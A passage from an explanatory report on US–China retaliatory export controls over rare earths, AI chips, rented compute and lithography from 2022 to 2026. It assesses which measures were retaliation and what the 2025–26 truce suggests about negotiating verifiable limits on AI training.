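# Tit-for-tat export controls in the AI supply chain and what they teach about negotiating AI limits

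## Export controls, retaliation and bargaining: the terms and tools

An export control bars firms from sending an item, service or technology to a given buyer, country or use without a government licence. Since 2022 the United States and China have responded to each other's controls on the minerals, machines, chips and skilled people that artificial intelligence depends on, and since 2025 they have traded some of them away.

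The clearest case is from the autumn of 2025. On 29 September the US Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half-owned by those companies, a change known as the affiliates rule. Ten days later China's Ministry of Commerce ordered foreign manufacturers to obtain a Chinese licence before exporting certain goods that contain even traces of Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, and within two weeks each government had suspended its new rule for a year.

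Both suspensions are still in effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes most American export controls, extended its suspension to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China's ministry extended its own to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Officials and reporters call the Busan arrangement and its extensions the truce.

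### From ore to data centre

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that they can cut others off. The AI supply chain has several, and different parties control them.

China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). It also dominates the mining and processing of nearly all the rare earths, according to *Hall of Mirrors*, a commentary from the Egmont Institute, a Brussels think tank. Chipmakers need small quantities of rare earths in their equipment. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, explains that dysprosium keeps the magnets in chipmaking machines strong at high temperatures, and that yttrium compounds line the chambers in which plasma etches silicon.

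The most important of those machines are lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced ones. American companies lead in the software engineers use to design chips. Washington therefore controls part of this stage directly and part of it only through an ally.

American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of them. Chinese processors have also relied on these factories. According to Geopolitechs, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip popular in Chinese data centres, in 2024 and found parts from TSMC of Taiwan and from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea.

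Data centres turn chips into compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models. Here the dependence runs both ways. China makes very large numbers of transformers, the electrical equipment that every data centre needs, and Luck and Gray's *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions* counts this among America's weak spots. Chinese firms, meanwhile, rent compute abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by The Straits Times, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent.

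No country has a monopoly on skilled people, and they take their knowledge with them when they move. Both governments have responded by restricting what their own nationals may do for the other side. Washington bars "US persons" from supporting advanced chipmaking in China. Beijing's rules of October 2025, which the truce has paused, would require Chinese citizens to get a licence before helping foreign rare-earth producers, and would treat hiring and consulting as exports.

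### How an American control works

BIS draws its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can attach a licence requirement to an item, a destination, a buyer or a use, and it can impose one on a single company through a private "is informed" letter.

Its best-known instrument is the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American officials have specific grounds to regard as a risk to US national security or foreign policy. BIS created it in 1997 to deal with nuclear proliferation, but its use has since grown far beyond that purpose. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts an average of 10 Chinese additions a year from 2014 to 2018, then 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. According to the affiliates rule in the Federal Register (2025), an interagency committee can add a name by majority vote but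 needs unanimity to remove or change one. Any one department can therefore block a delisting, which makes it harder for the US to keep a promise to remove a company than to carry out a threat to add one.

The effect of a licence requirement also depends on how officials handle applications. Each Entity List entry carries a licence review policy, the standard by which officials judge applications. A "presumption of denial" amounts to a ban, while "case-by-case review" may be little more than paperwork. Slow processing can also restrict trade. In a CSIS survey of chip and information technology companies in March 2026, 56 per cent reported average review times above 180 days. A government can thus tighten or loosen a control without changing the published rule, which complicates any bargain to lift one.

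Two further rules extend US export controls abroad. The foreign direct product rule covers goods that foreigners make with American technology, software or equipment, even if the goods never enter the United States. BIS used this rule to claim authority over ASML's Dutch-built machines until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls. Under the de minimis rule, US controls apply to a foreign product only if the controlled American content inside it exceeds a set share of the product's value.

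The newest American rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, combines these pieces to control rented compute. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, a supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence to provide covered AI chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that gives "significant" compute to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. There is no de minimis exception. The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing speed in US chip rules. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has a TPP of a little under 16,000, so the threshold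 is about 760 of them. Linked data centres count as one, which stops an operator from splitting a large cluster into small ones on paper.

TPP matters beyond this rule because it gives both governments a ready unit for expressing a ceiling. But it measures only what the hardware could do, so a cluster running a weather model has the same TPP as an identical cluster training a model to design weapons.

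### How a Chinese control works

China developed its export controls later than the United States and learned from the American example. The National People's Congress's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) combined powers previously held by separate ministries into one national framework, which had long been a government aim, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Issues New Export Control Law and Related Policies* (2020). The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers most of it.

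China's authorities publish a control list of "dual-use" items, which have both civil and military applications. Exporters of listed items must apply for a licence and document the end user. The authorities also keep a register of restricted foreign buyers, and they can put an unlisted item under temporary control for up to two years or ban exports of a listed item to a particular country. MOFCOM, the commerce ministry, used the country ban in December 2024, when it announced that it would in principle permit no exports of gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials to the United States. It has suspended that near-ban as part of the truce, now until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026).

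Article 48 of China's export control law explicitly authorises countermeasures against any country that endangers China's security or interests "by abusing export control measures". The American act, by contrast, limits controls to national security and specific foreign policy aims such as human rights, according to CSIS.

The law also holds foreigners outside China liable for violations, and a regulation of October 2024 enabled MOFCOM to license their trade. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), the rare-earth rule that followed the affiliates rule, applied this power. A foreign-made magnet, or a component containing one, would need a Chinese export licence if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value, or $1 in a $1,000 component. The notice also covered listed goods that foreigners make with Chinese rare-earth technology, regardless of who mined the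 ore. Licence applications involving logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, memory chips of 256 layers or more, or AI with potential military uses would be reviewed case by case. Geopolitechs remarks that these chip thresholds nearly match those in American controls.

*China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025), an alert from the law firm Jones Day, calls this China's first use of extraterritorial export controls. Geopolitechs disagrees, citing South Korean press reports that Beijing had already written to Korean manufacturers after its April 2025 rare-earth controls, telling them not to supply the US military with equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths. Either way, US and Chinese export control tools are now very similar.

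| What the tool does | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Names restricted buyers | Entity List | Restricted-buyer register under the 2020 law |
| Reaches firms that listed companies own by half or more | Affiliates rule (suspended) | Ownership clause in Notice 61 (suspended) |
| Covers foreign goods made with home technology | Foreign direct product rule | Technology clause in Notice 61 (suspended) |
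| Covers foreign goods with home content | De minimis rule | 0.1 per cent clause in Notice 61 (suspended) |
| Restricts the country's own nationals | "US persons" rule for chipmaking | Rare-earth assistance rule (suspended) |

The Busan exchange was easy to draw up because both sides had a 50 per cent ownership rule, and each could set its own aside and see the other do the same. No export control matches a limit on AI in this way.

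### The vocabulary of the bargain

A retaliatory cycle is a series of measures in which each side responds, at least in part, to the other's last move. CSIS traces one through the spring of 2025: the United States imposed tariffs in April, China began requiring licenses for rare earth exports, the United States cut off chip-design software, and a deal in June undid much of this. Retaliation may not be the only motive for a measure. The Egmont Institute suggests that the October rules also served to keep manufacturers from moving production out of China, and dates alone cannot show how much each motive mattered.

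Leverage is the ability to make the other side act by imposing a measure or offering to lift it. China's control of rare earths gave it leverage in June 2025, when Washington dropped its new controls and allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in return for rare-earth licences. Using leverage can also weaken it. Washington restored access to the chip-design software after a few weeks, but by then Beijing had moved funding to Chinese competitors, and CSIS reports that Beijing's urgency did not fade after the controls ended.

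A bargaining chip is a measure that a government adopts or keeps in order to trade it away. In the same weeks, Washington restricted exports of ethane, a raw material for plastics in which CSIS found no clear national security relevance.

Linkage means making a concession in one field depend on a concession in another, as Washington would do if it licensed more chips only after Beijing accepted a ceiling on AI training. The two governments have not gone that far. In September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed a formal AI dialogue with the Chinese leadership in the same week that he announced the truce's extension, but ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) describes them as separate matters. The dialogue would include a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents, which is useful but not yet a negotiated limit. A negotiated limit is an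 agreed ceiling, ban or duty concerning AI training, compute or dangerous uses, such as a promise by both countries to train no model above a stated amount of compute.

Verification is how each party checks that the other is keeping a limit. Trade pledges are easier to verify than limits on AI because both countries have records of shipments. Those records allowed Bessent to say in September that China was on course to buy the 25 million tonnes of American soybeans it had promised but was falling short on other farm goods. A training run happens inside a building and may leave no trace outside it except an electricity bill, so a limit on AI needs checks designed for the purpose.

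A snapback is a clause that quickly restores lifted restrictions if a party breaks the agreement, so someone has to judge whether a party has broken it. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) resembled one because it scheduled the affiliates rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026. But the rule would have returned on that date whether or not China had kept its commitments.

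### Kept for security or kept for sale

Governments justify nearly every control on security grounds, so the justification doesn't show which ones they would trade away. A better test is what would make the government lift the control. A control serves security if the government would lift it because the danger had changed, and is a bargaining chip if the government would lift it in return for a concession on something else.

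According to CSIS, the United States used to adjust export controls when an adversary's behaviour, the technology or the threat changed, and did not offer them in negotiations. The suspension of the affiliates rule departed from that practice. BIS had argued that listed companies could get round their restrictions by setting up new foreign firms, which is a real problem. A month later Bessent announced the rule's suspension in a television interview, and the law firm ArentFox Schiff pointedly noted that the news did not come from the agency that had issued the rule. The suspension notice reported no fall in the risk of evasion.

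Other cases are harder to classify. BIS (2026) presented the November rule on rented compute as a way to stop firms from circumventing existing chip restrictions, and Washington has not publicly offered to trade it. MOFCOM said the rule departed from the two leaders' consensus and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, MOFCOM still extended the pause on its gallium ban. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing was keeping "a re-escalation switch". The gallium ban now works as a bargaining tool, whatever its purpose was in 2024.

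CSIS thinks bargaining with export controls is a mistake altogether. Allies who joined a control on security grounds will hesitate next time if Washington traded away the last one, and foreign buyers have a reason to design out American goods that a dispute might cut off. This objection is serious, and it is strongest when Washington gets soybean purchases or tariff relief in return. It is much weaker when Washington gets a limit on the same danger that the control guards against. Relaxing a chip control in return for a ceiling on dangerous AI training replaces one safeguard with another, which is sound only if the ceiling can be verified and the control can be restored.

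To find out whether such measures can secure verifiable limits on AI, a negotiator first has to establish which past moves were actually responses to which, including those made through third countries and through rules on people. The negotiator then has to measure the remaining leverage and decide which controls the country can do without. After that, the negotiator has to choose what to ask for, how to verify it, the order in which the two sides act, and terms that can survive the first dispute.

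## Telling retaliation from coincidence: chips and minerals, 2022 to 2026

A negotiator who wants Beijing to lift a licensing requirement on mineral exports has to know why Beijing imposed it. If Beijing was retaliating against an American chip rule, easing that rule may persuade it to lift the requirement. The same concession would achieve very little if Beijing wanted the requirement anyway, to protect its own manufacturers or track where its metals went. A list of dates is a poor guide to motive, because any later move can look like a response to an earlier one.

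### Four tests for a reply

Timing is the easiest test to apply, but it misleads most often. A short gap between two moves is evidence of retaliation only if such moves are rare. Suppose China imposed six notable export controls a year, on dates unrelated to Washington's actions. The chance that at least one would fall within t days after a given American rule would be 1 − e^(−6t/365), or about 5 per cent for three days, 15 per cent for ten days and 99 per cent for nine months. A gap of days is therefore some evidence of a reply, but a gap of most of a year is not. American rules also tend to leak before publication, so Beijing may have drafted a very quick reply weeks earlier.

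A measure has a mirrored design if it copies the other side's tool or targets the same supply chain. Because China learned from the American system, a copied clause may be imitation rather than retaliation. Mirroring is stronger evidence of retaliation when the copied measure is only a few weeks old.

A government that says it is retaliating is probably telling the truth, but one that cites only national security may be hiding retaliation to avoid a legal problem. World Trade Organization rules allow for security measures but forbid members to retaliate on their own authority.

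The hardest test is whether the move would probably have come anyway. Groundwork laid before the supposed trigger suggests that it would, as does a motive unrelated to the other side. If Washington later withdraws a rule and Beijing keeps its "reply", the reply had some other purpose. Quite often a ministry has already prepared a measure for other reasons, and the other side's move only determines when it is issued.

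### Chip rules and the first mineral licences

BIS began the present cycle on 7 October 2022 by releasing the rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule required licences to send China the most powerful AI chips, computers containing them, and certain machines for making advanced chips. It also extended American controls to foreign-made goods bound for Chinese supercomputers.

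China complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022 and imposed no mineral controls that winter. On 3 July 2023 it announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium from 1 August. That was 269 days after the American rule, so the timing test gives no evidence that China was retaliating against it. However, there was a closer trigger in the Dutch and Japanese export controls, which both governments had adopted under American pressure. The Dutch government had published its licence rules for lithography machines on 30 June, and Japan's controls on chipmaking tools were due to start on 23 July.

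Chipmakers use both gallium and germanium, so China's export licences struck at the supply chain that Washington had restricted. But the licences applied to every destination, and the ministry gave national security as its reason. China's near-monopoly on primary gallium also gave Beijing a separate motive, because licensing lets a government see who buys and for what. Beijing was most likely answering a coalition that had formed over nine months, so a negotiator could not expect it to drop the licences in return for the repeal of any single American rule.

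The next pair of measures looks like a much clearer case of retaliation. The 2022 rule had covered a chip only if it combined high computing speed with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and kept selling to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), announced on 17 October 2023, dropped the connection condition. BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* later described the 2023 rules as reinforcing those of 2022. Three days after the 17 October announcement, China announced stricter licensing of graphite from 1 December.

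China's October notice on graphite came three days after the American rule, which suggests retaliation, but the other evidence for it is weak. China had controlled some graphite since 2006. The notice tightened the rules for three sensitive types but dropped temporary controls on five less sensitive ones, which would be odd in a retaliatory measure. There was also another possible motive, since graphite goes mainly into battery anodes and the European Union had opened an investigation into subsidies for Chinese electric cars on 4 October. The American rule may have determined the date of the announcement, but it probably determined little else.

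### December 2024: a ban within a day

On 2 December 2024, BIS issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*, which extended American authority over chipmaking tools made abroad. In the same package, it restricted the high-bandwidth memory used with AI processors and added 140 organisations, nearly all Chinese, to the Entity List.

China responded the next day with MOFCOM's *关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告* (2024), a notice tightening controls on dual-use exports to the United States. Clause one bans dual-use exports to American military users or for military purposes. Clause two imposes the near-ban on gallium and other minerals and stricter checks on graphite buyers. The notice also threatens legal action against anyone, in any country, who passes the Chinese-origin goods on to Americans.

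This pair easily passes the timing test. Assuming six controls a year, a one-day gap would arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. The design also points to retaliation, since Beijing targeted only the United States and extended its rule to third countries a day after Washington extended its own. The ministry cited security and non-proliferation and did not mention chips, but The Straits Times describes the ban as retaliation for the Biden administration's widening chip curbs, and nothing suggests that Beijing was about to single out the United States unprovoked. Beijing could respond so quickly because its new regulation on dual-use exports had taken effect on 1 December and the press had been reporting the coming American rule for weeks.

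Beijing's later concession is also informative, because the truce suspended only clause two of the notice. CISTEC's *中国商務部による輸出管理条例等に基づく米国向けの両用品目に対する輸出管理の強化について* (2024), a briefing that the Japanese trade-control centre revised in November 2025, points out that exporters still needed licences for the minerals and that the ban on military buyers continued. Beijing kept that ban, which is equivalent to Washington's long-standing restrictions on Chinese military users, and paused the part that served as a reply.

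### Spring 2025: tariffs, rare earths and the June deal

The spring measures began with tariffs, so the first moves had little to do with AI. Trump announced a 34 per cent "reciprocal" tariff on Chinese goods on 2 April. On 4 April China announced a matching tariff, required licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths, and barred dual-use exports to 16 American organisations. The commerce ministry confirmed the export ban, according to *商务部：暂停实施2025年第21号公告的相关措施2个月* (2026) on the Phoenix news site (凤凰网).

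China announced its tariff, the listing of the 16 organisations and the rare-earth licences on the same day in April 2025, so timing does not distinguish them. They differed in what happened once the pressure eased. The tariff had matched the American one to the percentage point, and China cut it when Washington cut its own. The ministry has also paused the listing. The rare-earth licences remain in force, because the truce suspended only the wider controls that followed in October. Beijing seems to have wanted a rare-earth licensing system for its own sake and used the tariff fight as an opportunity to introduce it.

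The two governments agreed in Geneva on 12 May to cut tariffs for 90 days. On 13 May BIS issued guidance warning companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could breach American rules, because the chips had probably been made with American technology. The guidance was almost certainly not retaliation, since BIS announced the same day that it would not enforce the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips, and the guidance was part of what it offered instead. But on 2 June MOFCOM called the guidance a violation of the Geneva consensus, along with curbs on chip-design software and a plan to revoke Chinese students' visas.

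The American curbs on chip-design software and ethane in late May look like retaliation for China's slow approval of rare-earth shipments after the Geneva agreement. American and European carmakers were running short of magnets, and on 30 May Trump accused China of violating the agreement. The curbs did not copy any Chinese measure, and Washington gave little public explanation for them, so the main evidence is how they ended. Trump and Xi spoke on 5 June, their negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June, and both governments had confirmed a deal by the end of the month. By 2 July Washington had lifted the curbs, about five weeks after imposing them, and a danger that justified cutting off chip-design software would not normally have passed so quickly.

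As its part of the June deal, China agreed to approve rare-earth licences faster, but it kept the licensing requirement. Washington kept the Ascend guidance. Sales of Nvidia's H20 chip resumed soon afterwards.

### Autumn 2025: two prepared moves collide

BIS put the affiliates rule into force on 29 September 2025, two weeks after Chinese and American negotiators had met in Madrid. China published its six October notices ten days later, on 9 October. On the assumption above, a gap of that length has a 15 per cent chance of coincidence. But China's national holiday ran from 1 to 8 October, so Beijing answered on the second working day after the rule took effect.

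Besides the extraterritorial rare-earth rule, the six notices covered industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026), as well as rare-earth processing equipment and more rare-earth metals. Officials cannot write that many technical lists in ten days, especially over a holiday, so most of the package must have existed before the affiliates rule did. The most likely exception is the ownership clause that matches the affiliates rule, which Beijing could have added late. MOFCOM complained on 12 October that Washington had introduced one restriction after another since Madrid, and gave the affiliates rule as an example.

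The American rule was not retaliation either. The US Treasury had applied a 50 per cent ownership test in its financial sanctions for years, and BIS had a plain enforcement reason to adopt the same test. BIS had even tried to soften the effects with a temporary licence, which allowed many transactions in allied countries and transactions with joint ventures headquartered in the United States or an ally (Skadden, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). Beijing still saw thousands of Chinese-owned subsidiaries come under American restrictions at once.

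Trump responded one day later, on 10 October, by threatening an additional 100 per cent tariff and controls on critical software from 1 November. Neither took effect, because he and Xi met in Busan on 30 October.

### What the truce suspended

The Busan terms were mostly about trade. China promised to buy soybeans and to act against the export of fentanyl ingredients, and Washington halved its fentanyl tariff. Both suspended port fees on each other's ships. Each government also suspended its newest export controls. MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025) suspended all six October notices on 7 November, one day before four of them were due to take effect. MOFCOM's *商务部公告2025年第72号* (2025) suspended clause two of the minerals ban on 9 November, and the American suspension began the next day.

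China also agreed to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. A general licence is a standing permission for repeated shipments to an approved customer, and the ministry that grants it can decline to renew it. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* therefore goes too far in saying that the licences effectively remove controls China had kept since 2023. The American concession was also reversible, and BIS did not give up the argument behind the rule. Paul, Weiss' *White House Announces One Year Suspension of Export Controls Affiliates Rule* records that the agency said it would keep evaluating the security risks of unlisted affiliates during the pause.

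The first suspensions ran for about a year and the next for two months. Bessent announced the extension in September 2026 after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng, and said the two sides were exploring a bigger deal in place of "a series of smaller things", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*. Negotiators held a video call on Friday 6 November, and both governments published their extensions within days. DIGITIMES reported the American one on 7 November in *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). Ma (2026) reported for Global Times, in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, that China's followed on 9 November and also covered tariffs, port fees and sanctions on 11 companies from its "unreliable entity list".

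| Measure | Government | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates rule, September 2025 | United States | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Six notices of 9 October 2025 | China | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Listing of 16 US organisations, April 2025 | China | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Near-ban on minerals for the US, December 2024 | China | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
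| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users, December 2024 | China | In force |
| Rare-earth licences, April 2025 | China | In force, eased by general licences |
| Chip and chipmaking rules of 2022 to 2024 | United States | In force, with some chip sales licensed |

### Friction under the truce, May and June 2026

The truce did not bar new controls of other kinds. On 31 May 2026, in the same month as a Trump–Xi summit in Beijing, the United States issued guidance on Chinese firms' overseas subsidiaries. The guidance concerned a rule in place since 2023, under which BIS required a licence to send advanced AI chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was.

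On 22 June China put ten American firms on its export control list and barred 46 from government procurement. MOFCOM said it was responding to "malicious actions" by the US government, and *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* (Seth, 2026) identifies the provocation as the Pentagon's recent designation of leading Chinese technology companies as linked to the military. The form of the response fits that explanation, since both governments listed named firms. The timing alone would suggest a response to the guidance instead.

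Beijing's listing was openly a reply, and it also protected China's hold on rare earths. The ten names included MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass rare-earth mine in California, and USA Rare Earth. Both companies are trying to build a supply that does not depend on China, and the listing bars anyone, in any country, from sending them Chinese dual-use goods. Wendy Cutler of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Seth that the listing showed how fragile the truce was. But the reply was narrow, as Beijing did not reinstate the controls it had suspended, and the truce was extended in September.

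### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS published its rule on rented compute for public inspection on 16 November 2026 and put it into force three days later. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets a 12 million TPP threshold for data centres that serve Chinese companies, and several of its other provisions also matter to the tit-for-tat cycle.

BIS now requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it sees a high risk that the chips will be diverted to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status under American export rules. Some of the harshest effects of a measure aimed at China may therefore fall on Southeast Asia.

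Data centres that were already providing Chinese companies with compute above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Counting from 19 November, the deadline is 17 February 2027. Officials will review applications case by case, so they can be strict or lenient. Commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies, are exempt. Morrison Foerster warns that BIS made "contestable" assertions about the legal status of data centres that had served Chinese customers before the rule.

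Nothing Beijing did in the preceding weeks would explain the rule as retaliation. China had extended its side of the truce only a week earlier. The stated reason for the rule was to close a gap, and the gap was real. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces it to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls. A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could therefore lawfully rent one in Malaysia. Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited", so some version of it would very probably have come anyway.

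Its timing seems to owe more to American politics. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to the scandal surrounding Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who lost his post as chief executive that month and regained it after lobbying by Trump. According to The Straits Times, press reports had linked Huang to an alleged Chinese spy, and the Republicans had just lost the midterm elections. Both gave momentum to members of the Washington establishment who wanted tighter controls. The four tests were designed for pairs of moves, and there is no pair here to assess.

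### Beijing's warning, and what it did a week later

China protested on 17 November. Global Times reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security and interfering in trade between Chinese companies and other countries. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction" in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

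Beijing's pause on the minerals ban was due to end on 27 November, but the ministry extended it on 24 November. If the ministry had done nothing, the ban would have returned automatically, and Beijing could have retaliated without the awkwardness of announcing a new restriction.

Reports differ on how long the extension lasts. The Straits Times wrote that it brought the minerals pause into line with the parts of the truce that expire on 10 January. But the ministry's own text, dated 23 November and printed in Xinhua's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》第二款暂停实施* (2026), says the pause runs from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports the same period. The original truce had the same 17-day gap between the two expiry dates, which suggests that Beijing just added two months to each. If the rest of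 the truce lapses on 10 January, Beijing will still have the minerals ban in reserve and 17 days to decide whether to use it.

This restraint is evidence of a choice. Beijing has often protested against an American rule and then done nothing visible, which is hard to interpret. In this case, doing nothing would have amounted to retaliation, and officials had to act to prevent it. They did so even though they had publicly called the new American rule a departure from the leaders' consensus. So a new American chip control does not automatically end Washington's access to Chinese minerals, at least while Beijing sees something to gain from the wider arrangement.

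Several explanations fit the same decision. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official now at Georgetown University, told The Straits Times that China had probably planned the extension before Huang's return, and that announcing it early may have been a message to Trump. Xi and Trump had met in Shenzhen the week before and expected to meet again in December. Xi also has a party congress to prepare for in 2027. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told the newspaper that Beijing was being patient while Washington made up its mind, and that different American agencies had "different practices". His explanation was generous, because BIS had announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, and Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the truce negotiations.

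The most worrying explanation for a negotiator is that Beijing has only postponed its response. Zhou said that China's response would depend on the effect on Chinese companies, which is not yet visible. Existing data centres have until 17 February. Both of the truce's expiry dates come before then, and Beijing could retaliate by letting either one pass. An American inquiry into Chinese manufacturing overcapacity, which could lead to new tariffs, is also due to finish by the end of December.

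### Two accounts of the same moves

US officials describe their chip rules as security measures separate from trade. In the November rule, BIS argued that rented compute can be used to train models that support cyber-espionage, disinformation and the development of weapons of mass destruction, and called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Much of the record supports this. The 2023 rule closed a gap that Nvidia had found in the 2022 rule, and none of the chip rules from 2022 to 2024 was clearly a response to a Chinese measure. The exemption for recommender systems also suggests that officials tried to spare some ordinary commerce.

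Beijing says the same rules serve to contain China. Guo said that Washington was unjustifiably suppressing the development of China's high-tech industries, and some of the evidence for this comes from American officials. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. A government with that goal will restrict civilian companies along with military ones, as the November rule does. A Chinese company training a model to write advertising would need as much permission as one training a model for the army.

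These accounts conflict less than the two governments pretend. If general AI ability is itself a military asset, slowing a civilian industry is a security measure, and people in that industry will experience it as containment. Each side's conduct has weakened its case. Washington used ethane exports as leverage in 2025, and it now licenses H200-class chips for China on condition that shipments stay below half of the volume sold at home, according to a rule in the Federal Register. Beijing denounces long-arm jurisdiction but keeps rules that apply to foreigners who pass Chinese goods to Americans. Based on dates and contents alone, Washington's account explains the chip rules of 2022 to 2024 better than tit for tat does, but it hardly explains the curbs of May 2025.

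### What escalated, what stopped, and how fast

| Earlier move | Later move | Gap | What became of the later move |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip rule, 7 October 2022 | Gallium and germanium licences | 269 days | In force, eased by general licences |
| US chip rule, 17 October 2023 | Stricter graphite licences | 3 days | In force, eased by general licences |
| US chipmaking rule, 2 December 2024 | Minerals ban | 1 day | Suspended after 341 days, except for military users |
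| US tariffs, 2 April 2025 | Rare-earth licences | 2 days | In force, eased by general licences |
| Slow rare-earth approvals, May 2025 | US curbs on design software and ethane | Weeks | Lifted after about five weeks |
| Affiliates rule, 29 September 2025 | China's six October notices | 10 days | Suspended after 29 days |

The most dangerous moves were technical controls issued soon after talks, rather than the harshest measures. Washington issued three such controls: the Ascend guidance one day after Geneva, the affiliates rule two weeks after Madrid, and the remote-access rule a week after the November extension. None of the three was retaliation. The first helped to wreck the Geneva understanding, the second brought on the worst round of the cycle, and the third has so far brought only protests. Each time, the agencies could accurately say that the rule had long been in preparation, and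 Beijing could say that it had just made a deal and got a new restriction in return. An agreement that doesn't cover new controls leaves this problem unsolved.

Disputes spread less when retaliation is narrow. In June 2026 China responded to a US list by listing ten firms, and neither government widened the dispute. In 2025 the affiliates rule and the October notices did damage because they were broad and reached into third countries, threatening companies that had no part in the dispute.

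Both 2025 rounds stopped after the leaders spoke or met. In the June deal, Washington lifted curbs that were only weeks old, while China promised faster rare-earth licences but kept the licence requirement. In the autumn, each side suspended rules it had issued only weeks before. The two governments formally lifted or suspended the controls about four weeks after the leaders' first contact in the June round, and less than two weeks after it in the autumn. They could move this fast because companies had barely begun to adjust. The minerals ban stayed in force for eleven months. The chip rules at the centre of the dispute remain, as do the mineral licence requirements of 2023 and April 2025.

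Neither government traded away a control more than a year old in any of these rounds. The closest case is Washington's loosening of restrictions on H200 sales, which it did outside the truce. A bargain over AI limits would have to include some of the older controls, and the truce offers no precedent for that.

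## Lithography: when third countries hold the control

Washington cannot trade away one of the oldest controls on China's chip industry, because the Dutch government holds it. The Netherlands refuses to license exports of the best lithography machines to China, and Japan licenses exports of the main foreign alternative to the next-best Dutch machines. If the United States and China struck a deal over chipmaking tools, the Dutch and Japanese governments would have to carry it out, and neither took part in the Busan talks.

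### What the machines do

A lithography machine projects the pattern of a plate called a mask onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The finest spacing it can print in one exposure is about k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k is a process factor that cannot fall below 0.25. Advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres. Immersion DUV machines hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35 and lowers the limit to about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and, with an NA of 0.33, have a limit of about 10 nanometres.

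Chipmakers can narrow that gap by exposing the same layer several times with an immersion machine, shifting the pattern each time. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has made 7-nanometre-class chips for Huawei this way, though the method takes extra steps and produces more defective chips. Immersion DUV is the older technology, but China's home-made AI processors depend on it.

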